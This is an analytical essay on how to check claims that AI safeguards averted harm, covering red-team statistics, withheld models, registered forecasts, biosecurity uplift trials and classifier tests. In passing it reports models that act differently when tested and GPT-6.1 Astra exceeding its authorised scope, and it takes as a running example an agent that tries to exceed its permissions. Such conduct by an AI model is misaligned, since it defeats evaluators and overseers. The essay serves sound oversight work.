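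Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" on a fixed testing budget. In the main example, the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the risky one. If the risky model's rate is 1 in 100 prompts, the acceptable model is about 14 times more likely to give no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test set. If the risky model's rate is 1 in 1,000, the acceptable model is only 1.3 times more likely to do so.

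| Harm rate of the risky model | Prompts needed to double the odds of safety | Prompts needed to raise them tenfold | Chance that the risky model passes 520 prompts cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

The harm rate below which a clean result stops being useful depends on the testing budget. For a budget of at most 100,000 independent prompts, Kaur puts it at about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000. Below that rate, no clean result within the budget can double the odds that the model is the safer one. A service with a harm rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would give 14 harmful answers if it received a million such requests. Kaur does not say that any particular category of help with weapons falls below the threshold, because nobody has measured these rates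 well.

The same paper gives another figure that is easy to confuse with this boundary. At 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the risky model's harm rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. The harmful answer is stronger evidence below that rate, and the clean result is stronger above it. Kaur offers this as a defence of benchmarks, but the comparison becomes odd at higher rates. A risky model with a rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests the model is the safer one.

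Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team would break a risky model in 90 per cent of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10 per cent. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the team would break an acceptable model 85 per cent of the time, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A checker needs both rates. To estimate the first, the red team has to attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

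Developers can overstate these results without meaning to. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users.

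Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and the mathematics is decades old. But a checker can use it to turn "we found no harmful outputs" into a definite statement about which harm rates the test could have detected. A clean result is evidence about only one link in the chain, whether the safeguard stopped the AI from helping.

### Three classes of claim

The same arithmetic applies to years, flying hours and prompts, so how far anyone can test a claim depends largely on how many independent trials will be available and when.

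A claim can be tested now if it concerns a harm that happens often. Suppose that 1 per cent of new accounts on an AI service send scam messages without a filter, and 0.1 per cent with one. These are the rates from the first calculation, applied to accounts instead of years. If 331 accounts pass through the filter and none sends a scam, the likelihood ratio is 20. The developer can also leave the filter off for a random sample of accounts and compare the two groups.

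Developers can often test the intermediate steps towards a rare harm now, too. They can measure how often a classifier blocks questions about growing a dangerous virus, how long a skilled team takes to get round it, and how many banned users return. They can also test the model with its safeguards off. Together, the results can support a claim that the safeguards made an attack harder, even if nobody can test the attack itself.

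Other claims become testable later, when a comparable system appears without the safeguard. This is most likely to be an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and the original developer cannot enforce any safeguard. If a company claims that only its classifiers prevent its model from being used in a wave of attacks on hospitals, an open-weight model with the same skill at such attacks would test that claim. Overall scores may be a poor guide to whether the two models match in that skill. The test also requires that the open-weight model reach people who would misuse it, and that somebody be looking for the harm.

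Claims about one-off events on an unprecedented scale cannot be tested. Suppose a company shuts down an experimental model and says the model would otherwise have escaped human control and caused a global disaster. No such disaster has ever happened, so there is no base rate to compare the claim with. Experts can estimate how likely the disaster was, but later models will differ from the one the company shut down, so no later event will show whether the estimate was right.

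A claim is only as testable as its least testable link. The checker should still classify each link separately, because some can be tested even when the whole claim cannot. If a company says it averted a pandemic by blocking a user, for example, the block can be tested now. Claimants can sometimes move a claim into a more testable class by acting early. If they keep the model's weights, others can test the model again later, and if they register a prediction beforehand, nobody can rewrite it to fit the outcome.

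### Withheld models

Withholding a model as a safeguard leaves very little evidence. A classifier at least produces logs of what it blocked, but a withheld model has no blocked requests to log, and only people the company lets in can study it.

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or post abuse on social media. OpenAI released the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

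By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By the time of the full release, others had released larger language models. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore have prevented harm only for a matter of months.

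When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This covered only the smaller versions, since the public did not yet have the largest one. The company had monitored public websites and forums, where it found discussion of misuse by people who seemed to know little about machine learning, but no working code. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other models, and it said it could not rule out misuse by states or other skilled groups. If, hypothetically, such monitoring would have caught misuse half the time, finding nothing was only twice as likely without misuse as with it.

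A quiet period after the full release would not settle whether the delay had averted anything. The preparedness paradox applies here too, since one of OpenAI's stated aims was to give people time to prepare, and their preparation could explain the quiet. A quiet period does count against a different claim, that the model would always have been too dangerous to publish. That claim can be tested only until stronger models arrive, because anyone who wants to mass-produce fake news will then use those instead.

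A checker can learn more from the intermediate releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Once the 774-million version became public in August, withholding the full model denied a propagandist only 0.19 points on this scale. It would be hard to defend a claim that withholding it for those last three months averted a great deal of harm, at least if the harm depended on readers finding the text credible. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, so the concern about misuse had some basis.

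OpenAI itself made the more modest claim that the delay gave it time to study the risks. That claim can be tested against what people did with the time. OpenAI published samples of the models' output to help others detect synthetic text, gave four outside institutions access for research, and built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text but that it judged not accurate enough to rely on alone. Even sympathetic researchers differed on the exercise. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a similar model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

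In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber security skills. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, meaning the share of reported flaws that were not real. She argued that the company could justify withholding the model as a public service while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another commentator, Ajder, thought the claims appeared substantial.

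Both of Khlaaf's missing figures could be measured now. Independent experts with access could run the model and the older tools on the same software and count the real flaws each one found. This would not require a public release, so danger to the public cannot by itself explain why nobody outside the company has done it. The obstacle is the company's control of the evidence, and a checker should record that instead of calling the claim untestable.

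A company's silence can also be weak evidence that its claim is inflated. In an invented example, companies with sound claims publish such figures 80 per cent of the time and companies with inflated claims 40 per cent, so silence is three times as likely from a company with an inflated claim (60 per cent against 20). But a company may have good reasons for silence, such as giving software makers time to repair flaws before attackers learn of them. The checker can ask for the figures again once the repairs are out.

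OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra raises a different problem, because the worry was what the model might do by itself, as well as what people might do with it. In September 2026, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that the company had shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

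OpenAI, or an auditor it admits, can measure how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions in a set of test tasks. If it does so in one task out of a hundred, a few hundred tasks will be enough to detect it. It is much harder to establish whether releasing the model would have led to a catastrophe. Observing a rival's model won't settle this, because two equally capable models may differ in how often they exceed their instructions, depending on how each company trained them. A later release of GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't settle it either if OpenAI had retrained the model in the meantime.

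Later models are therefore better evidence about claims of dangerous skill than about claims of dangerous behaviour. Even for skill, the checker has to wait until an open-weight model catches up. That wait is also roughly the longest delay that withholding the model could have caused, assuming that nobody steals it and no rival releases an equal one first. If open models take three months to catch up, the test comes soon, but the safeguard achieved little. If they take three years, the safeguard may have achieved a great deal, but by then companies will have repaired software and changed their defences, so a harmless release in year three would be poor evidence that a release in year one would have been harmless.

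General rankings give only a rough idea of how far open models lag behind a withheld model. A checker should estimate the lag for the skill in question by periodically giving the best open models the tasks published for the withheld model. If an open model succeeds and people misuse it as the company predicted, the claim gains support, though the misuse may come from different people in different circumstances. If the developer has published no tasks, the checker needs its cooperation to make this comparison.

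### What to write when testing stops

For a claim that is not testable, the checker should state which links were tested, where testing stopped and why, and what weaker claim the evidence supports. "Unverified" is a poor summary, because many readers take it to mean "probably false", and it does not distinguish a claim that nobody could check from one that nobody has tried to check. "No evidence that the safeguard averted a catastrophe" has the same fault. An invented verdict on a blocked user might read:

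> Reviewers confirmed from the logs that the classifier refused all 40 of this user's requests. With the safeguards off, the model answered 31 of them. Reviewers found no way to test whether the user would have gone on to cause a pandemic, and four experts' estimates of the probability ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20. The evidence supports the claim that the safeguard denied useful help to a possible attacker, but it does not establish whether the safeguard averted a pandemic. If an open-weight model with similar skills appears, reviewers will look again at whether attackers could switch to another source of help.

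The verdict should include the experts' range, even though it is wide. If the highest estimate is far below one half, as it is here, the checker can add that the averted-harm claim is probably false. That conclusion comes from the estimates for the claim's links, not from the fact that the claim can't be tested.

Where the estimates run from very low to very high, the checker should leave the question open. A decade without a catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of 1.09, is very weak evidence that a safeguard works and no evidence that it doesn't. Someone who thought the claim 30 per cent likely before the check should still think it about 30 per cent likely afterwards, unless one of the testable links has given them a reason to change that estimate.

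Some systems have been as reliable as their makers hoped, though nobody could have proved beforehand that they would be. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Nobody could have demonstrated before the switches went into service that they would meet this requirement. The outage showed that years of good service had not guaranteed another good year.

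A government may still have to decide whether to require a safeguard when nobody can demonstrate its benefit. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about software, advised treating such a decision openly as a social and political judgement about acceptable risk, rather than claiming more than the technical evidence could prove. A regulator who follows this advice can require the safeguard because the possible harm is large and the cost is modest, without having to believe that the safeguard has already averted a catastrophe.

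## Record the prediction before the outcome is known

A developer that waits until the end of a quiet year can pick whichever estimate of what would have happened without its safeguard makes the safeguard look best, and nobody can tell whether it would have given the same estimate a year earlier. Registering a prediction prevents this because the developer has to give its estimate before the year begins.

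### What to write down

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs companies' computer networks. For 100 customers, the developer also runs a monitor that stops the agent when it tries to exceed its permissions. Ten other customers have declined the monitor. The developer expects to claim in a year that the monitor prevented serious incidents, so it first files the following prediction.

| Item | Entry |
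|---|---|
| Harm and threshold | The agent causes an outage or loss of data that costs the customer more than $1 million |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Probability without the safeguard | 30 per cent for each customer |
| Probability with the safeguard | 3 per cent for each customer |
| Early signs | Within six months, the agent tries to go outside its permissions at about 60 per cent of customers |
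| Comparison group | The ten customers without the monitor, listed by name |
| Judge | A loss assessor who does not work for the developer |
| Result that counts against the claim | No serious incident at any of the ten |

The registration needs to include the probability of an incident both with and without the monitor, because the claim is about the difference between them. If the probability is 30 per cent without the monitor and 3 per cent with it, the expected number of incidents averted among 100 protected customers is 27. A developer that registered only the 3 per cent would be predicting that few of its customers will have an incident, which might be just as true without the monitor.

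The developer should list the comparison group by name when it records the prediction. Otherwise, if ten of those customers have no incident, the developer can decide afterwards that they were never comparable, perhaps because they used the agent only for minor jobs. If that objection is valid, it was already valid when the developer made the prediction, and those customers should have been left off the list.

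The judge should be an outsider, especially when it is a matter of opinion whether a threshold has been crossed, because the choice of judge can then decide the result. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The claimant also has to prove when it made the forecast. It can publish the forecast or file a copy with a regulator or journal. If the details would help an attacker, it can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and check that it matches, because altering even one character would change the code.

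### Only one branch gets a score

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it does not happen (0.3²) and 0.49 if it does (0.7²). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30 per cent does best on average by answering 30 per cent.

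The 100 protected customers go through the year only once, with the monitor on, so the results can be used to score the developer's prediction of 3 per cent with the monitor but not its prediction of 30 per cent without it. A competitor with identical customers could register 3 per cent with its monitor and 90 per cent without. The two companies would earn the same score on their protected customers, although one would claim 27 averted incidents and the other 87.

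For rare disasters, even the observed outcome is nearly useless for scoring a prediction, because it takes centuries without a disaster to tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

### Ways to score the missing branch

A claimant can predict the steps that come before the harm. The developer reached its 30 per cent baseline by estimating that the agent would try to go outside its permissions at 60 per cent of customers, and that half of those attempts would end in a serious incident if nothing stopped them. The monitor logs every attempt it halts, so a checker can check the 60 per cent estimate among the protected customers too. If the agent made such an attempt at only 10 of the 100, the baseline was far too high, even if every attempt would have ended in a serious incident. A correct forecast of the attempts would not test the estimate that half of them would end in one.

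The developer can test the whole estimate on the ten customers without the monitor. If 30 per cent of unprotected customers suffer a serious incident within a year, the chance that none of the ten does is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8 per cent. If the monitor makes no difference and the true rate is 3 per cent, that chance is 74 per cent. Before the year begins, the developer can work out what each result would mean.

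| Serious incidents among the ten | Probability if the rate is 30% | Probability if the rate is 3% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 73.7% | 26 in favour of 3% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 22.8% | 1.9 in favour of 3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 3.2% | 7.4 in favour of 30% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.3% | 102 in favour of 30% |

Suppose the year ends with no incident among the ten customers in the comparison group. Someone who was 80 per cent confident in the developer's figure beforehand, with the 3 per cent rate as the only alternative, should now be about 13 per cent confident. The claim that the monitor averted 27 incidents among the other customers depends on that figure, so it also loses most of its support. A single incident would have been weak evidence either way, so a developer that wants a clear answer needs a larger comparison group.

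Like the earlier figures for quiet years and clean red-team results, the 2.8 per cent figure holds only if somebody would have noticed an incident and the trials are independent. If only half of all incidents are noticed, the visible rate is 15 per cent, and the chance that all ten customers appear quiet is 20 per cent. If instead the ten customers are five pairs of subsidiaries, and each pair shares one network, there are only five trials and the chance is 17 per cent.

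Safeguards that are missing by accident also provide a comparison. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Even if none of them misused that access, this would be weak evidence about the public, because outside vendors had vetted these users. But a registered forecast of how many dangerous requests the classifiers catch per million exchanges could have been tested here, if Anthropic kept the transcripts and ran the classifiers over them afterwards.

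If a question will never resolve, a checker can still score the forecasters on related questions that have, and those who did well deserve more weight on the unresolved one. The best example so far concerns AI and epidemics.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected numerical estimates of a harm that AI developers mostly describe in words. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, and their panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best generalist forecasters from geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each panellist estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then repeated the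 estimate under a series of assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts gave the 0.4 per cent estimate for the influenza scenario, so it is a fall from 1.25 per cent, not from 1.5. It also depends on more than AI companies, since it assumes that governments require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Some of the experts came from AI-biosecurity workshops, which might attract people who already think the danger is high, but the generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of the effect of AI abilities.

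These predictions are unusually complete, with a defined harm, a period, and a probability with and without the safeguards. But if 2028 passed without an epidemic, they would give little support to a claim that the safeguards had averted one. Suppose that AI does enable half of non-experts to make influenza, that both measures are in place, and that the experts' figures are exactly right. By the earlier formula, the probability that the measures averted an epidemic that year would be (0.0125 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004), or about 0.85 per cent, even though they would have removed about two thirds of the risk.

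The forecasts have been poor on questions that have since been resolved. Most panellists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, and models had probably met another of the conditions. The experts' forecasts therefore implied a 2028 risk of 1.5 per cent, although the experts did not know this at the time.

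The next forecasts erred in the opposite direction. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a new panel of 77 people before the results of a randomised trial were known. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and the internet and the others with only the internet.

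| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Forecast, median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast, median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to do well on tests later than it did, and had been too quick to expect it to help beginners in the lab. This is a reason to register early signs that are close to the harm, such as whether novices can grow a virus, rather than scores on a written test. The new panel may already have reached that conclusion. Surveyed after o3 had met the first panel's condition, its members put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, compared with the first panel's 1.5 per cent. The comparison is only rough, because the panels had different members and the new one answered a slightly broader question.

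After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Parry and colleagues also scored the panel on 12 questions with known answers and picked out the best fifth, 15 people. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk had been 0.18 per cent, against 0.3 for the whole panel, and the trial brought it down to 0.10. Scoring forecasters on related questions helps only a little. Even among these 15 people, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a seventyfold spread. The scores also came from a single survey connected with one trial, so they are weak evidence of skill at predicting epidemics.

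The survey's panel stated in advance what it would conclude from possible results of a future trial, a practice worth copying. If a repeat found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent. A claimant who registers conditional forecasts like these cannot decide afterwards that an unwelcome result was irrelevant. The panel also forecast that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030, and this forecast can still be scored.

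### Capability thresholds as half-made predictions

Developers already publish capability thresholds, which resemble registered predictions. Each threshold names an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. This implies that a model with the ability and no safeguards would cause serious harm. A claim of averted harm also needs a prediction of how often that harm would occur, which the thresholds don't give.

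The harm itself is fairly well defined. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If someone claims that OpenAI's safeguards averted "severe harm", the amount of harm they mean could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which document they have in mind.

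Small differences in wording matter too. California's law on frontier AI counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of 50 people. The Oregon poisoning described earlier killed nobody, so it would not meet OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths. Whether it would meet California's depends on what counts as a serious injury, since 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital. Someone has to decide how to classify such cases before the event.

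The frameworks do not give a probability for the harm, as Collman and colleagues found for five companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, collected the wording of twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of these policies come close to stating a prediction.

| Developer | What the policy specifies | What a checker would still need |
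|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | How many novices would try, and how many would succeed |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | How much harm |
| Magic | A tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure | How many more attacks would follow |
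| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | What harm the answers would do |

None of the thresholds that METR quotes for biological weapons, cyber attacks or automated AI research gives an expected rate of harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest because it refers to expected harm, which is a probability multiplied by an amount, but it gives neither figure. The xAI limit has a number, but that number measures how well the safeguard works, and a model could meet it even if there were no attackers.

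OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of harm for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The framework contains no figures, but they may exist inside the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require developers to publish such estimates either. It requires them to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and makes risk estimates optional.

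Some developers rate the risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A checker can see that the estimate went up, but cannot score either rating against outcomes unless Anthropic states whether "low" means, for example, one in a hundred or one in a million.

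Crossing a threshold is also not a forecast that harm is likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated models as past a threshold when they could not rule it out, without direct evidence that the models had reached it. This caution is sensible, but a company that turned on its safeguards because it was unsure cannot later cite that decision as proof that it foresaw a disaster.

Under OpenAI's framework, when the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. If it published those conditions before each release, along with a predicted rate of harm, outsiders would have most of what a registered prediction requires.

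### How registration goes wrong

If a predicted event is vague, both sides can claim to have been right. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that ties its safeguards to what its models can do, set a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Before anyone had to apply the threshold, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the first meaning five weeks later. A claimant can find such problems in time by asking two outsiders to judge a few invented outcomes under the draft rules, then rewriting any rule on which they disagree.

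Someone who makes enough forecasts will get some right by chance. If a company lodges 20 independent alarming predictions, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does, and the company can publicise that one. Sealed forecasts make it easier to hide the failures, because the company can leave them unopened. A register should therefore number every entry, publish the total, and set a date for opening each one. The checker then scores all of them.

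Claimants may also move a threshold after seeing how close they are to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the policy's ninth version in under three years. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the May version rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and it now requires one that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, made to fit the threat it has in mind. Judging by ConductAtlas' summary, the new threshold looks harder to meet, so a model might cross the old one but not the new one.

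A company can have honest reasons to revise. Anthropic (2026) explained the larger rewrite in February by saying that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were released before the studies finished. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

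Whatever the motive for rewording a prediction, the checker scores the original wording against the outcome and treats the new wording as a new prediction that starts on the day of the change. Anthropic makes this possible by keeping its old versions online, most of the recent ones with the changes marked. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

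A failed forecast is hardest to handle when people acted on it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, its people mend their ways, and the city survives. Judged by the outcome, Jonah was wrong. Forecasts like this are called self-defeating, and an AI developer that publishes an alarming forecast should hope that it prompts people to prevent the harm.

If six of the ten customers without the monitor are alarmed by the developer's 30 per cent forecast and cut back what the agent is allowed to do, only four remain as a fair test. At the claimed rate, the chance that all four have a quiet year is 24 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for all ten, so a quiet year is no longer strong evidence against the developer. But a developer with a bad forecast could also claim that customers had cut back when they had not. The developer should therefore make the forecast conditional from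 the start ("if customers keep the agent's present permissions") and register how it will measure their response, for instance by comparing the permission settings on 1 January and 30 June. If the settings have not changed, the developer cannot attribute the quiet year to customers' caution.

Sealing the forecast until the year is over would keep it from changing anyone's behaviour, which would make the test cleaner. But if the developer believes its own 30 per cent forecast, sealing it would mean letting about three of the ten customers suffer a serious incident they might have avoided. The developer should warn the customers and accept the messier evidence. Sealing is defensible if the people at risk could not act on a warning, or if they are warned privately and only publication is delayed.

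## Estimate independently what would have happened without the safeguard

Registering a prediction stops a developer from changing its baseline after the event, but the baseline may have been wrong from the start. In the network monitor example, the developer itself estimated that 30 per cent of unprotected customers would suffer a serious incident. A checker needs to estimate this figure without relying on the developer's judgement. There are five main ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

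| Method | What it compares | Assumption it rests on | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | People with an unguarded AI model and people without one | The volunteers and the model resemble those in the claim | Hardly anyone succeeds in either group, or much stronger models have come out |
| Safeguards-off test | The same model with the safeguard off and on | The model behaves in the test as it would in use | The model remarks that the test is not real, or cheats |
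| Risk model | Calculated harm with no assistant, an unguarded one and a guarded one | The experts' inputs are roughly right | A small change to one input changes the answer a lot |
| Natural comparison | Places, periods or models with and without the safeguard | The groups would otherwise have fared alike, and blocked users stay put | Harm rises in the unguarded group when the other gets the safeguard |
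| Historical base rate | The future and the past | The conditions behind past events still hold | One disputed event changes the rate a lot |

### Randomised uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the feared attackers and give a random half a model without safeguards. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and assessors score the results without knowing who had the model.

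*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, the one whose results Parry and colleagues' panel overestimated. The 153 novices worked for eight weeks, some of them with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI whose safety classifiers were off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

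A difference of one person is very weak evidence. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

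Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI hindering novices. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so the models probably did help a little. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would be a mistake, because the same analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

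A checker can use the uplift to calculate the largest share of successes a safeguard could have prevented. If an unguarded model makes success 1.42 times as likely, about 30 per cent (1 − 1/1.42) of the successes among novices using it would not have happened without it. A safeguard could prevent no more than that share, even if it denied novices all help from AI. The interval around this estimate runs from zero to 62 per cent. At the central estimate, a novice who succeeded with the model would probably have succeeded without it.

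The trial compared unguarded models with no model, so it did not test a safeguard. Measuring how much of the uplift the classifiers remove would have required a third group using the same models with the classifiers on. New trials meant to support averted-harm claims should include that group.

These results are of limited use now because the models are old. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because someone could build better tools on top of the models. In late 2026, a sceptic therefore can't cite the trial to show that AI gives novices no useful help. A claimant who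 argues that uplift has grown since the trial would need a new trial to show by how much.

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on written tests of what a model knows. Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned this practice in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Hong and colleagues cite them for the point that such tests leave out the hands-on skill needed to carry out a laboratory procedure.

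OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly answers this criticism. OpenAI agrees that hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, and says that it chose four tests aimed at that skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which 36 virologists had averaged 22 per cent. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41 per cent, below the 54 per cent that OpenAI uses as a strong scientist's score. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology, but says that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

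This reply concedes a good deal, because the test still consists of written questions rather than laboratory work. The trial suggests that this difference matters. The novices could use OpenAI's o3, which had already matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and hardly any of them finished. However, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models. The trial can't show whether the low completion rate reflects the models' limits or the novices' inexperience in using them.

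### Safeguards-off tests

A safeguards-off test needs a matching test with the safeguards on, because the safeguards' effect is the difference between the two results. Evaluators send the same requests to the same model in both conditions and grade the answers by the same rules.

Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which apply a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The model answered 86 per cent of a set of synthetic attack prompts without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also reports a comparison on prompts sampled from human red-teamers' attempts.

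| Set-up | Share of red-team prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no classifiers | About 16% |
| Safety training only | About 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier on questions | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers on questions and answers | 0.5% |

The classifiers cut successful attacks about twentyfold on the synthetic prompts and about 28-fold on the human ones, so the proportional reductions are roughly similar. But the baseline success rate was 86 per cent in one test and 14 per cent in the other, so a developer could report very different totals for the harmful help its classifiers had denied, depending on which prompts it used. The right set is the one that more closely resembles real attackers' requests, which a checker can look for in the developer's logs.

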